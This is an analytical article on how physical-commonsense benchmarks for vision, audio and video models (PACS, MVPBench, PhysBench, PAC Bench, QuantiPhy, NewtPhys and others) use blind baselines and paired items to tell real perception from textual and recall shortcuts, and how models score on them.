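A model's accuracy on questions about weight or texture is evidence about perception only if the model had to see or hear the objects to answer. Researchers check this with blind baselines, in which they give a model only part of the input and compare its accuracy with chance.

### What each baseline rules out

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists text-only, single-frame and shuffled-order tests among the usual checks. Benchmarks that include sound allow a few more.

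| What the model receives | What a score well above chance would mean |
|---|---|
| Question and answer options only | The wording gives the answer away |
| Objects without the question | Some kinds of object are the right answer more often than others |
| Question and one still picture | Many items need neither sound nor motion |
| Question and soundtrack | Many items don't need the picture |
| Question and shuffled frames | The order of events rarely matters |

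A serious problem with video benchmarks that have written answer options is that models can answer many of the questions from the text alone. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) gave 17 models only the questions and options from three such benchmarks, and all the model families scored more than 20 points above chance. On VideoMME, one of the three, GPT-4o scored 47.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

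In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran similar attacks on 115 video benchmarks. On 35 of them, models that saw no frames came within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy with the video, or beat it. This was true of 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% of those released in 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that answers are easier to guess from the text when language models help write the benchmarks, as they now often do. They left out benchmarks that need sound, including PACS.

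PACS is well protected against this shortcut because its answer options are "Object 1" and "Object 2", in arbitrary order. Swapping the objects changes the right answer but not the question, so a model that receives only the question averages 50% over the two orders. Yu and colleagues did not run a question-only baseline, and they would have learned very little from one.

The test that withholds the question matters more for PACS. If 60% of the questions asked for the tougher of two objects, a model that always chose metal over paper could score about 60% without reading any of the questions.

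### The PACS baselines

Yu and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of inputs:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both objects (picture, video and sound), no question | 51.9% |
| Question and picture | 51.2% |
| Question and sound | 50.9% |
| Question and video | 51.5% |
| Question, picture and video | 52.5% |
| Everything | 55.0% |

The paper concludes that the answer can't be inferred from the objects alone, and that low scores with one kind of input show that all three matter. But the model with every input scores only 55.0%, equivalent to reliably answering 10% of the items and guessing on the rest. A model this weak would probably miss most shortcuts too, so the low scores are poor evidence that a stronger model would find none.

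The models' design explains much of their weakness. Each model combines encoders, networks that turn a picture, sound, video or text into a list of numbers. Yu and colleagues took encoders that other researchers had trained separately, left them unchanged, and trained only a small network on top. That network had to learn from 11,044 items how, for example, the numbers for a question about breaking relate to the numbers for a picture of a vase.

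Models given only the question and one picture of each object can score higher than this baseline. In the same paper, CLIP scored 56.3% and UNITER 60.6% with these kinds of input, compared with 51.2% for the baseline. Unlike the baseline, both had already learned to connect words with images.

The single-input scores also rise with a different model. In *Robust Disentangled Counterfactual Learning for Physical Audiovisual Commonsense Reasoning*, Qi, Lv and Ma (2025) tested AudioCLIP with one kind of input at a time. It scored 59.2% with pictures, 57.9% with sound and 58.7% with video, against 60.0% with all three. Combining the inputs therefore added only 0.8 percentage points to its best single-input score. This doesn't show whether the items require combined inputs, because a better model might use the extra information.

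Song and colleagues offer a way to express how much of a score the known shortcuts leave unexplained. If a model has accuracy *s*, chance is *c*, and the best restricted model beats chance by *ε*, the remainder is:

*s* − *c* − *ε*

Merlot Reserve's 70.1% is 18.2 points above the 51.9% scored by the baseline without the question, but 9.5 points above UNITER. Answering from one picture is legitimate because the model still sees the object, but an item that can be answered this way doesn't test hearing or the perception of motion. These gaps also rule out only the shortcuts that somebody has tried. A fair test for a model of late 2026 would run that same model with and without each input.

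Merlot Reserve's own set-up restricts the test in a different way. It scores each object separately and picks the one with the higher score, so it never considers the two together. This is good enough for a question about weight, because a model can estimate each object's weight separately. It works poorly for "Which object could fit in the other?", where the answer depends on both objects. A model that scored 70.1% this way may have answered few questions of the second kind.

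### What sound adds

For the human comparison, Yu and colleagues split the 243 items into two halves that shared no videos. Five people answered the first half with sound and the second without, and the other five did the reverse, so nobody answered the same item twice.

| | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of five) | 96.3% | 90.5% |
| Merlot Reserve, large | 70.1% | 68.4% |
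| Merlot Reserve, small | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| AudioCLIP (with sound), CLIP (without) | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| Yu and colleagues' baseline model | 55.0% | 52.5% |

People got about 23 items wrong without sound and about 9 with it, a drop of roughly 60%. Sound reduced the larger Merlot Reserve's errors by only about 5%.

The human gain from sound is probably larger than it would be for ordinary objects, because the filter for clips favoured objects that are hard to identify by sight. The answer key also came from people who could hear the clips. The unanimity rule removed items these people found ambiguous, but no step removed items that were ambiguous only without sound.

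Yu and colleagues suggest that Merlot Reserve gained so little because the sound in its earlier training was mostly speech and because its audio format may be too coarse for sharp noises such as tapping. Its input was also limited to four video frames 0.8 seconds apart, with 1.6 seconds of sound around each. That covers about four seconds of a clip that lasts 7.6 seconds on average, so the input could leave out a revealing tap.

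Differences in training, rather than sound, may account for most of AudioCLIP's 3.7-point lead over CLIP. The two models use the same picture and text encoders, yet AudioCLIP scored 59.2% in Qi and colleagues' test with pictures alone, nearly three points more than CLIP.

Another experiment shows that AudioCLIP does use sound. Yu and colleagues found that its accuracy in this test fell from 60.7% to 57.9% when they silenced one object's soundtrack, and to 55.0% when they exchanged the two objects' soundtracks. After the exchange, a model that ignored sound would still have scored 60.7%, while one that relied entirely on sound would have switched its answer every time and scored 39.3%. Some of the drop may have come from the mismatch between sound and image, since a cardboard box that rings like metal is unlike anything in the training data.

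*How Much Physics Can Vision Learn from Audio?* (2026) confirms that sound carries physical information that a picture mostly lacks. It used the internal representations of existing models to predict an object's quality factor, a measure of how slowly its vibrations die away. A wine glass has a high quality factor and a rubber ball a low one. The rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.73 for the best audio model and 0.28 for CLIP, which was given single frames. PACS models may therefore gain little from sound because they use it badly, even though it contains useful information.

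How much sound helps also depends on the task. The web page *Do you hear it?* presents AVIP-Bench, a small set of clips in which people drop objects. Models received each clip as sound only, as video only, and as both together. Adding sound usually helped them identify the outcome, such as a bounce, but rarely helped them name the object or its material. One likely reason is that the outcome can be heard in these clips, whereas PACS clips end before anything breaks.

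*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) describes a test that requires both video and sound. Each item has one soundtrack and two silent videos, or one silent video and two soundtracks, and the model has to find the match. The two source clips are identical except for one feature, such as two drum strikes instead of three. Without the soundtrack, a model can only guess which video is right. However, matching drum strikes doesn't require knowing what drums are made of or how they break.

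### Whether the material test isolates reasoning

Yu and colleagues wrote PACS-material, a set of questions about what the objects in the same pairs are made of, to separate mistakes in recognising objects from mistakes in reasoning about them. For each material that only one object in a pair had, they filled in one of six templates, such as "Which item is probably made of ___?" The test set has 445 items.

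AudioCLIP scored 75.9% on these and 60.0% on the main questions, a difference of 15.9 points (the paper incorrectly gives 15.0). The margin of error on the difference is about five points if the items are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the added difficulty of physical commonsense reasoning.

Part of the gap between the material questions and the main questions may instead come from their wording. The material questions are short, nearly identical and similar to the captions AudioCLIP's encoders were trained on. The main questions are more varied and can describe scenarios, such as swinging an object in a sock. AudioCLIP answers by choosing the object whose representation is closest to that of the question, which works much better for a short description like "made of glass" than for a scenario.

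The comparison also counts mistakes in perceiving other properties, such as size, as reasoning failures. Shape and size are the relevant properties in more than a third of PACS questions, and a model can recognise both objects' materials but still misjudge which object is larger.

The labels also differ. Three people had to agree on each answer in the main set, whereas Yu and colleagues describe the material labels as relatively noisy. Noise lowers the material score, so cleaner labels would probably widen the gap. The choice of pairs probably raises the material score. Nineteen of the 228 test pairs produced no material questions, mostly or entirely because both objects had the same materials, and such pairs are likely to be harder to tell apart.

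The gap therefore shows that recognising materials is not enough to answer PACS questions, but it doesn't measure reasoning. A better control would be to ask the model about the properties each question depends on. For example, researchers could ask which object is larger and which is more flexible before asking about covering one with the other. If the model gets both facts right but the main question wrong, poor perception is not a good explanation for the error. Researchers could also supply the facts in writing, as Jassim and colleagues did when they replaced the GRASP videos with descriptions.

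### Scores of later models

Qi and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models on PACS. Gemini scored 65.7%, Qwen-VL 55.7% and GPT-4V 51.3%. GPT-4V's score is within the range expected from guessing, and all three models scored below Merlot Reserve, which had been trained on PACS items and scored 70.1%. Qwen-VL and GPT-4V can't process audio, so their scores belong with the no-audio scores in the comparison above.

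These models are several generations old, and the leading models of late 2026 appear to have no public scores on the full PACS test set. The closest substitute is Gemini 3.0 Pro's score of 90.0% on the 200 PACS items in VKnowU. However, Jiang and colleagues selected those items, and the score doesn't show how many of them the model could have answered from a single picture.

Qi and colleagues used a vision-language model, Doubao-1.5-vision-pro, to describe the objects' physical properties in words. AudioCLIP scored 63.4% when given these descriptions in place of the objects, compared with 60.0% with visual and audio input. This suggests that newer models might succeed by extracting the relevant properties from visual input, since a paragraph of Doubao's text was enough to convey them to AudioCLIP.

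### Knowledge of typical objects as a shortcut

A model may need only an object's name to answer a question about it. If it recognises a dumbbell, it can recall that dumbbells are heavy without judging how heavy this one is. Most blind baselines don't detect this, because the model still needs the picture to identify the object.

*VIPHY* (Singh, Qasemi and Chen, 2022) distinguishes reasoning about what is in view from using knowledge built up from past experience. A person can count the wheels on a bicycle in a photograph, but also knows from encountering many bicycles that they have two wheels, and can use that knowledge without a picture. Singh and colleagues wanted to measure the second ability, so they gave all the models only text, including those that can take in images.

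They generated the answers automatically from large collections of annotated photographs:

- **Colour.** A vision-language model named the colour of each object in the photographs. The 14,000 objects can each have several typical colours out of a list of 11.
- **Size.** A program took the area of the box around each object, adjusted it for the object's estimated distance from the camera, and compared objects that appear together. This produced 43,000 comparisons.
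- **Position.** The program worked out which of two objects is usually higher up in a given room, such as a kitchen or an office.

Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the output of each model. They also built CapBERT, a text-only model trained on image captions but not on images. The table gives the best result among the four vision-language models for each task.

| Task | CapBERT (text only) | Best vision-language model | People |
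|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 70.5% | 80.0% (CLIP) | 97.5% |
| Size | 83.7% | 82.7% (FLAVA) | 94.3% |
| Position | 69.9% | 65.8% (ViLT) | 95.1% |

Images helped with colour but not with size or position. The one-point lead on size is too small to matter much, although it grew to almost ten points when the objects had more specific names. The human scores for size and position come from two of the paper's authors, who judged 100 relations. The models date from 2022 or earlier. Still, if a model that has never been given images can compare typical sizes with 84% accuracy, a visual benchmark about the sizes of familiar objects may mostly be testing whether the model can name them.

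Recall is part of physical commonsense, and people use it all the time. The trouble is that a high score doesn't show whether a model would notice an exception. Suppose that 90% of a benchmark's objects are typical of their kind. One model relies on recall and gets 95% of the typical items right but only 10% of the others. A second model examines each object and gets 85% right in both groups. Their pooled accuracies are:

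- **Recall:** 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5%
- **Examination:** 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 85% = 85%

The model that ignores exceptions comes out ahead. A robot that picks up an overfilled suitcase would be better off with the other one.

Models trained on PACS may have picked up such expectations. Zong, Ding and colleagues argue in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Physical Audiovisual Commonsense Reasoning* that existing models rely mainly on vision, which leads them to spurious correlations. In a possible example from Qi and colleagues, pairs of a plastic and a metal object are common in the training data, while pairs of plastic and styrofoam occur only three times. A model given the rare pair might mistake the styrofoam for metal because metal usually accompanies plastic.

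A name-only baseline would measure the shortcut by giving the model the question and two object names, such as "lemon" and "vase", but no video. The names should be the ones people choose after seeing a single picture of each object, because a name like "plastic lemon" contains information that the video is supposed to provide. The difference between the name-only score and the score with video would show how much the model learned from the video of these particular objects.

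### Paired videos with opposite answers

Benchmark builders can also design items so that shortcuts fail. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduced MVPBench, which has 55,000 items from nine video sources, including first-person recordings, robot interactions and intuitive physics tests. Each item is paired with another that has a very similar video, the same question and the opposite answer. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

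Under this rule, guessing on two-option items succeeds 25% of the time. A model that relies on a bias does worse. If it chooses its favourite answer with probability *p*, independently each time, it gets both items right with probability:

*p*(1 − *p*)

This is at most 25%, when *p* is one half, and falls to zero if the model always gives the same answer. For example, in *Vinoground* (2024), a benchmark about the timing of events in short videos, GPT-4o had to choose between two captions without seeing any frames, and it was right on both members of a pair only 10.0% of the time. By the formula, that corresponds to choosing the same caption about 89% of the time, a bias that ordinary scoring would not have shown.

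On MVPBench, people scored 92.9% and the best open model 40.2%. The model's score is low partly because it gets credit only when it answers both items in a pair correctly. If its successes on the two items were independent, it would answer about 63% of single items correctly (0.634² ≈ 0.402). These scores date from June 2025, and Meta FAIR's leaderboard ranks newer submissions on a smaller set of about 5,000 items.

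Pairing videos prevents a model from answering from memory only when both videos show things with the same names. If one video shows a brick and the other a sponge, a model can still answer both questions from memory. PACS items allow a weaker pairing, where the same two objects appear with two questions that have opposite answers, as with the lemon and the vase. Scoring such items together would detect a model that ignores the question, but not one that answers by recalling how plastic and ceramic usually behave.

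### A test with a hollow dumbbell

To separate recall from perception, a pair of videos needs to show one typical and one atypical object that look the same. Suppose a benchmark builder films two dumbbells with the same shape and paint. One is solid steel and weighs five kilograms, and the other is a hollow plastic stage prop that weighs about 100 grams. In each video, somebody taps the dumbbell and nudges it across a table, next to a full one-litre bottle of water, which weighs about a kilogram. The question is whether the dumbbell or the bottle would be harder to lift.

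| How the model answers | Steel dumbbell (right answer: dumbbell) | Hollow dumbbell (right answer: bottle) | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls that dumbbells are heavy | Right | Wrong | 0% |
| Always expects a trick | Wrong | Right | 0% |
| Guesses | Right half the time | Right half the time | 25% |
| Judges weight from sound and movement | Usually right | Usually right | High |

The second row shows why to include the steel dumbbell. If every object in the test were a prop, a model could do well by always giving the answer that contradicts the object's appearance.

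Two checks would make the result easier to interpret. One is to run the same items with one still picture from each video. The dumbbells look alike, so no model should score above 50% on single items, and a higher score would mean that something visible, such as the paint, reveals which one is the prop. The other is to have people take the test with sound and video. If they can't tell the dumbbells apart, the clips don't contain enough information, and a model's failure isn't evidence about its perception.

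To pass the full test, a model would still have to recall what hollow plastic sounds like when tapped. The pair separates that general knowledge from a fixed belief about dumbbells.

An atypical object doesn't test perception if the question doesn't depend on what makes it atypical. For example, PACS asks whether a plastic lemon or a vase is easier to break into pieces, and a model that took the lemon for a real one would still choose the vase. To find the PACS items that do test perception, researchers could have people answer from the objects' names alone and select the items where the names lead them to the wrong answer. If these made up 5% of the test set, the roughly 58 items would be enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about 13 percentage points.

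## Benchmarks with a fixed list of properties, and how models score on them

The mix of properties in PACS depends on what its question writers chose to ask about. Other benchmarks start with a list of properties and then add items for each one. VEC and Verb Physics do this with text alone, and since 2025 researchers have built several larger benchmarks that do it with images and video.

*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of subjects. It divides understanding of the physical world into four domains, with 19 subclasses in total: the properties of objects, the relationships between objects (such as position and motion), the scene (such as lighting, viewpoint and temperature), and dynamics (such as collisions, throwing and flowing liquids).

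*PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) focuses on what a robot needs to know before it handles something. It covers 12 properties, plus affordances and constraints. A constraint is a condition that prevents an action, such as an upside-down pen holder when the task is to put a pen in it.

Two of the benchmarks require numerical answers. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models' estimates of the size, speed and acceleration of moving objects. FysicsEval, which Han, Yang and colleagues introduced with their own model in *OmniFysics* (2026), covers 11 properties that engineers use in simulations.

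*NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set, about 141,000 question-answer pairs. To generate them, the researchers placed 3D scans of 109 everyday objects in reconstructions of 53 real places, then simulated how the objects fall, collide and deform.

| Benchmark | Date | Size | Source of the right answers | Best score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysBench | January 2025 | 10,002 items | Graduate students, partly using simulated scenes | 49.5% (GPT-4o) | 95.9% |
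| PAC Bench | June 2025 | Over 30,000 labels | Agreement between two annotators, for properties | 49.4% on six properties (Llama 4 Maverick) | – |
| QuantiPhy | December 2025 | 3,355 items | Simulations, depth cameras and objects of known size | 53.1 (GPT-5.1) | 55.6 |
| FysicsEval | February 2026 | 3,854 items | Not stated | 40.3 on numerical prediction (GPT-5) | – |
| NewtPhys | June 2026 | 141,000 items | A simulator, using material properties estimated by GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 lead | – |

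The scores are not comparable between rows. Random guessing gets 25% on PhysBench and NewtPhys, which have four options per question, while the QuantiPhy and FysicsEval scores include partial credit for numbers that are roughly right. All the scores predate the leading models of late 2026.

Models have improved quickly on PhysBench, the only one of the five benchmarks with results from two well-separated dates. Chow and colleagues tested 75 models, most of which scored around 40%. By February 2026, Han and colleagues had listed a score of 64.4% for GPT-5. Assuming that models guess whenever they don't know an answer, the share of answers known by the best model rose from 33% to 53%, compared with about 94% for people.

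### Which properties are on the lists

The next table compares the five lists with PACS. Percentages are shares of PACS questions. A dash means the published description doesn't name the property, although some items may still involve it.

| Property | PACS | PhysBench | PAC Bench | QuantiPhy | FysicsEval | NewtPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 23% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hardness | 18% | – | Yes | – | – | – |
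| Size | 15% | Yes | Thickness only | Yes | – | Yes |
| Flexibility or stiffness | 12% | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | Yes |
| Weight or mass | 7% | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Strength or brittleness | 7% | – | Partly | – | Yield stress | – |
| Density | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Material | Separate set | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Friction | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Elasticity (bounce) | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
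| Stickiness | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Temperature or heat | Some | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Behaviour of liquids | Some | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Speed or acceleration | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Sound | Some | – | – | – | – | – |

Weight appears in five of the six benchmarks, and size, stiffness and density are also common. Friction and elasticity appear in only two, and stickiness in one. Shape is the most frequent property in PACS, but none of the five lists includes it. One likely reason is that weight and density each have a single value, whereas the shape of an object such as a teapot can't be reduced to one number or chosen from three options.

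Two benchmarks can also use the same word for different knowledge. In PhysBench, temperature is a feature of the scene. The PACS questions about heat cover its effect on an object, such as whether a plastic lemon would survive in an oven. A model could recognise a hot scene without knowing that plastic softens when heated.

None of the five benchmarks uses sound, which limits how well they can test properties that a tap would reveal, such as whether a dumbbell is hollow.

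Starting from a fixed list of properties can make coverage much more even. In PAC Bench, the published shares of the 12 properties range from 4.4% for orientation to 11.2% for weight and stickiness. The six most common properties make up 57.5% of the labels, compared with about 80% in PACS. PAC Bench's effective number of properties is 11.7, where 12 would mean that all its properties were equally common. For PACS, the effective number is somewhere between 6.4 and 10.3.

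A fixed list of properties doesn't guarantee that a benchmark covers them evenly. In NewtPhys, the "material understanding" category has 21 question templates. Six are about Young's modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists stretching or squeezing, and six are about Poisson's ratio, which measures how much it bulges sideways when squeezed. Only three are about mass and two about density. The designers' interests shape this mix, much as the question writers' habits shaped the mix in PACS, but readers can see it in the templates.

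### Recognising a material and knowing its properties

On NewtPhys, models were better at naming materials than at estimating their properties. Cavada and colleagues report an average accuracy of 42.6% on questions about what an object is made of. On the other material questions, which cover mass, density, Young's modulus and Poisson's ratio, average accuracy ranged from 23.6% to 34.0%, so some averages were no better than guessing.

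Density was especially difficult. Cavada and colleagues point out that estimating it requires a model to judge both the object's volume and its material. They suggest that models do better at naming materials because that task resembles ordinary image classification, which many benchmarks already test.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of models' difficulty with density. To set up the simulations, Cavada and colleagues gave GPT-5 four views of each object, had it estimate the density and stiffness, and then checked the values by hand. For 20 objects, they compared the results with sellers' specifications. The volumes were off by 36.1% on average, but the masses by only 14.6%. Since mass is density times volume, many of the density values must be wrong in the direction that offsets the volume error. If a volume is 36% too large and the mass is right, the density is 26% too low. A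 model that knew the real density could then be marked wrong if two options were close together.

Stronger models were also only slightly better at these questions. From the weakest to the strongest of the 54 open models, accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points on materials and 16 on mechanics, but by 20 to 50 in the other four categories. The top group averaged only about 40% on materials. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, which were tested on a smaller set of 15,000 items, scored highest overall, with the open model InternVL2.5-78B close behind.

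Models did better when objects were soft. A soft bag visibly folds when it lands on a bench, but wooden and steel blocks both keep their shape, so the video contains little evidence about which is stiffer. This suggests that some wrong answers about stiffness are due to missing information in the video, but Cavada and colleagues have no human baseline to show how many.

### Scores on each PAC Bench property

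PAC Bench has the most detailed published scores by property. Gundawar and colleagues showed each model a picture with a box around an object, named a property and listed the possible answers. The main options for weight, for example, were light, medium and heavy.

The table covers 679 pictures from the web. The first column of figures gives the share of the most common label, which is roughly what a model would score by always giving that answer. The other columns give the highest and lowest model scores in spring 2025, leaving out Qwen VL Plus, which appears from its scores to have answered only a few questions.

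| Property | Most common label | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumability | 93.2% (non-consumable) | 93.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking) | 0.2% |
| Stickiness | 80.8% (non-sticky) | 96.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.0% |
| Complexity | 77.5% (several parts) | 85.0% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 0.4% |
| Density | 60.7% (high) | 58.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.0% |
| Sealing | 56.8% (unsealed) | 91.0% (GPT-4.1) | 2.7% |
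| Orientation | 55.9% (vertical) | 57.6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 15.8% |
| Capacity | 47.3% (can contain things) | 88.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 1.2% |
| Hardness | 43.7% (hard) | 43.9% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 12.8% |
| Thickness | 38.0% (thick) | 66.6% (Qwen2.5 VL) | 23.6% |
| Colour | 36.7% (multicoloured) | 36.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.0% |
| Contents | 36.7% (contains something) | 35.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.2% |
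| Weight | 35.5% (heavy) | 40.8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.0% |

On six of the 12 properties, including density and hardness, the best model scored within three points of what it would have scored by always giving the most common label. A score of 66.6% on thickness is therefore much better evidence of skill than 93.8% on consumability, which is almost no evidence at all.

Many of the low scores are poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.0% on weight, but 50.7% on weight in pictures from a humanoid robot. Guessing among the three weights would get about a third of the pictures right, so the answers that scored 0.0% were almost certainly in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

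The models probably scored low on consumability because they applied the word more broadly than the annotators did. The options describe consumable objects as "Edible, Burnable, Disposable", but annotators labelled only 6.0% of the pictures consumable. A model that took the description literally would call a wooden chair consumable, because it can burn, and be marked wrong. GPT-4.1 scored 5.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 7.0%, close to the score for calling every object consumable.

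Hardness has a similar problem. The options are hard, soft and brittle, but a glass bottle is both hard and brittle. A model that correctly described the bottle as hard would be marked wrong if the annotators had chosen brittle. Annotators also answered "don't know" for 18.6% of the pictures, but the model's prompt didn't include that option. If Gundawar and colleagues kept those pictures in the test, no model could score above about 80%.

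#### Affordances and constraints

For affordances, models had to list an object's possible uses, and a language model compared each list with one to three uses written by an annotator. The best model, Llama 4 Scout, averaged 40.9% when it needed to name only one of the annotator's uses. Nearly every model scored close to zero when it had to name all of them.

The strict version measures agreement with one person's choices as much as knowledge of objects. In the robot pictures, the most common entry was "act as weight", at about 18% of the uses. Almost anything can hold down a sheet of paper, so a model can describe an object's uses well and still leave this one out. PACS avoids this problem because its questions give the use, and the model chooses which of two objects suits it better.

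Models did even worse on constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average on the simulated scenes, 25.8%, and several models scored close to zero. The real-robot part of this test has only 53 questions. Gundawar and colleagues give its size as 2,727 scenarios in the main text but 53 in the appendix, and the scores are all multiples of 1/53. The right answer to every question is that the action is impossible, for reasons such as "No the plate is inverted." Because the test includes no possible actions, it can't detect a model that objects to every action.

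### Numerical estimates

A numerical answer can show how far off a model is. If a car is three metres long, a multiple-choice test would mark 3.1 metres and 31 metres equally wrong, even though 3.1 metres is a close estimate.

In QuantiPhy, a model receives a short video and one measurement, such as the diameter of a billiard ball, and has to work out another quantity. Li and colleagues describe the calculation as a matter of finding the scale *γ*, the real distance that one pixel represents:

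*γ* = real size ÷ size in pixels

Multiplying speed in pixels per second by *γ* gives the real speed, and acceleration converts the same way. Suppose a ball 57.4 millimetres in diameter appears 40 pixels wide and moves at 300 pixels per second. *γ* is 57.4 ÷ 40 = 1.435 millimetres per pixel, so the ball's speed is about 430 millimetres per second. When objects move towards or away from the camera, the scale changes, so the model also receives depth information.

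The score, called mean relative accuracy, gives partial credit. For an estimate *ŷ* of a true value *y*, the relative error is |*ŷ* − *y*| ÷ |*y*|. The score is the fraction of ten error limits that this relative error falls within.

The project's website lists error limits from 50% down to 5% in equal steps, while the paper lists limits from 90% down to 10%, with a last one at 5%. If the true speed is 50 centimetres per second and a model answers 66, its error is 32%. That earns 40 points out of 100 under the website's limits and 60 under the paper's, so readers need to know which limits were used to calculate a score.

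GPT-5.1 scored highest of the 21 models on the leaderboard, with 53.1, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 49.6. People scored 55.6. Unlike the human score on PACS, this is not an upper limit, because the participants judged the videos by eye and a program that counted pixels could do far better.

Li and colleagues report scores by type of motion and by the type of measurement the model was given, not by the quantity it had to estimate, so the results don't show whether models estimate sizes better than speeds. For flat motion, GPT-5.1 scored 46.3 when it was given a size and 56.2 when it was given a speed or an acceleration.

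FysicsEval uses the website's limits for its own predictions, which cover mass, density, stiffness, two kinds of friction, bounce, viscosity and several other properties. In February 2026, GPT-5 scored 40.3 on these numerical estimates, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 35.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.8. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were much closer on multiple-choice questions about whether a situation is physically consistent, scoring 89.9% and 89.4%.

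Han and colleagues don't publish FysicsEval scores for each property. They measured some real objects with laboratory instruments, including one that measures friction, to check their method for generating training data, but they don't say whether the benchmark's answers also came from laboratory measurements.

Many FysicsEval predictions probably test whether a model can recall a material's properties once it has recognised the material. Ordinary glass has a density of about 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre and a Poisson's ratio of about 0.23, whatever the object looks like. Mass, however, also depends on the object's size and whether it is hollow.

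### Whether models use what they see

If a model can estimate the speed of a car without the video, its score is weak evidence of perception. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the video and keeping only the question and the supplied measurement. In a separate test, they kept the video but multiplied the measurement by a factor, so the right answer changed in proportion.

| Model | Video and measurement | No video | Altered measurement |
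|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

Without the video, GPT-5.1 kept about 70% of its score and Grok 4.1 kept 93%. Models can evidently earn a lot of partial credit by answering with typical values. Most models still scored higher with the video, and GPT-5.1 gained 17 points.

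GPT-5 is an exception, because it did much better without the video. It also reached 53.7 when the prompt guided it through the calculation step by step, although the same prompt halved GPT-5.1's score. Something about the standard set-up probably lowered GPT-5's score, so 34.2 is a poor measure of its ability.

The altered measurements lowered every model's score. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' answers stay close to typical real-world values instead of following the number in the prompt. In videos of falling objects, GPT-5.1 often gave an acceleration close to standard gravity even when the video implied a different value. But the model didn't always ignore the altered number. In one published case, it used a car length of 5,670 metres throughout its calculation and still got a badly wrong answer. A low score on this test can therefore come from poor measurement as well as from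 reliance on typical values.

Cavada and colleagues tested for the same behavior in NewtPhys by covering the object each question asked about. Of 31 video models, 12 did better with the object hidden, most of them among the larger models. The researchers take this as evidence that these models answer from language knowledge. For example, a model can give a sensible answer about the mass of a board game without seeing it.

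The fact that 12 models scored higher with the object hidden is weak evidence, because if hiding it made no difference, chance alone would raise the scores of about half the models, or 15 or 16 of them. The size of each change matters more than its direction. The concentration of these increases among larger models is more informative than the count, since chance would not favour larger models.

The QuantiPhy results are stronger evidence that models rely on typical values, because they show how much of each score remains without the video. The two experiments also test different things, since hiding an object removes the evidence about it, while altering a measurement tests whether the model will accept an unusual value.

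### How NewtPhys scores relate to other benchmarks

Cavada and colleagues also argue that popular commonsense benchmarks are a poor guide to physical understanding. They took 41 vision-language models, averaged each model's scores on eight other benchmarks, and compared the averages with the models' NewtPhys scores. Their measure is the Pearson correlation:

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) ÷ √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

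Here *x*ᵢ is model *i*'s average on the eight benchmarks, *y*ᵢ is its NewtPhys score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the means over all 41 models. The correlation *r* is positive when models with an above-average *x*ᵢ also tend to have an above-average *y*ᵢ, and it equals 1 when the points (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) lie exactly on a rising line.

| NewtPhys score | Correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.81 |
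| Spatial reasoning | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Viewpoint | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Material understanding | 0.39 | 0.09 to 0.62 |
| Mechanics | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.60 |

The correlation is fairly strong overall and weak only for materials and mechanics, the two categories closest to physics. The ranges in the table are wide and overlap. They should probably be even wider, because the usual formula treats the 41 models as independent, but many belong to the same families and resemble one another.

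The correlations may also be weak because the models differ little on these questions. Most models scored not far above 25% on materials, so some of the variation in their scores may come from tendencies such as favouring a particular answer option, which would lower the correlation. If half of the variation in the material scores came from such tendencies, a true correlation of 0.55 would appear as 0.55 × √0.5 ≈ 0.39.

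"Commonsense" is also a loose description of the eight benchmarks. They include OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects, but not PhysBench. The result therefore shows that general skill with images is a weak predictor of NewtPhys's material and mechanics scores, but not how well other physical benchmarks would predict them.

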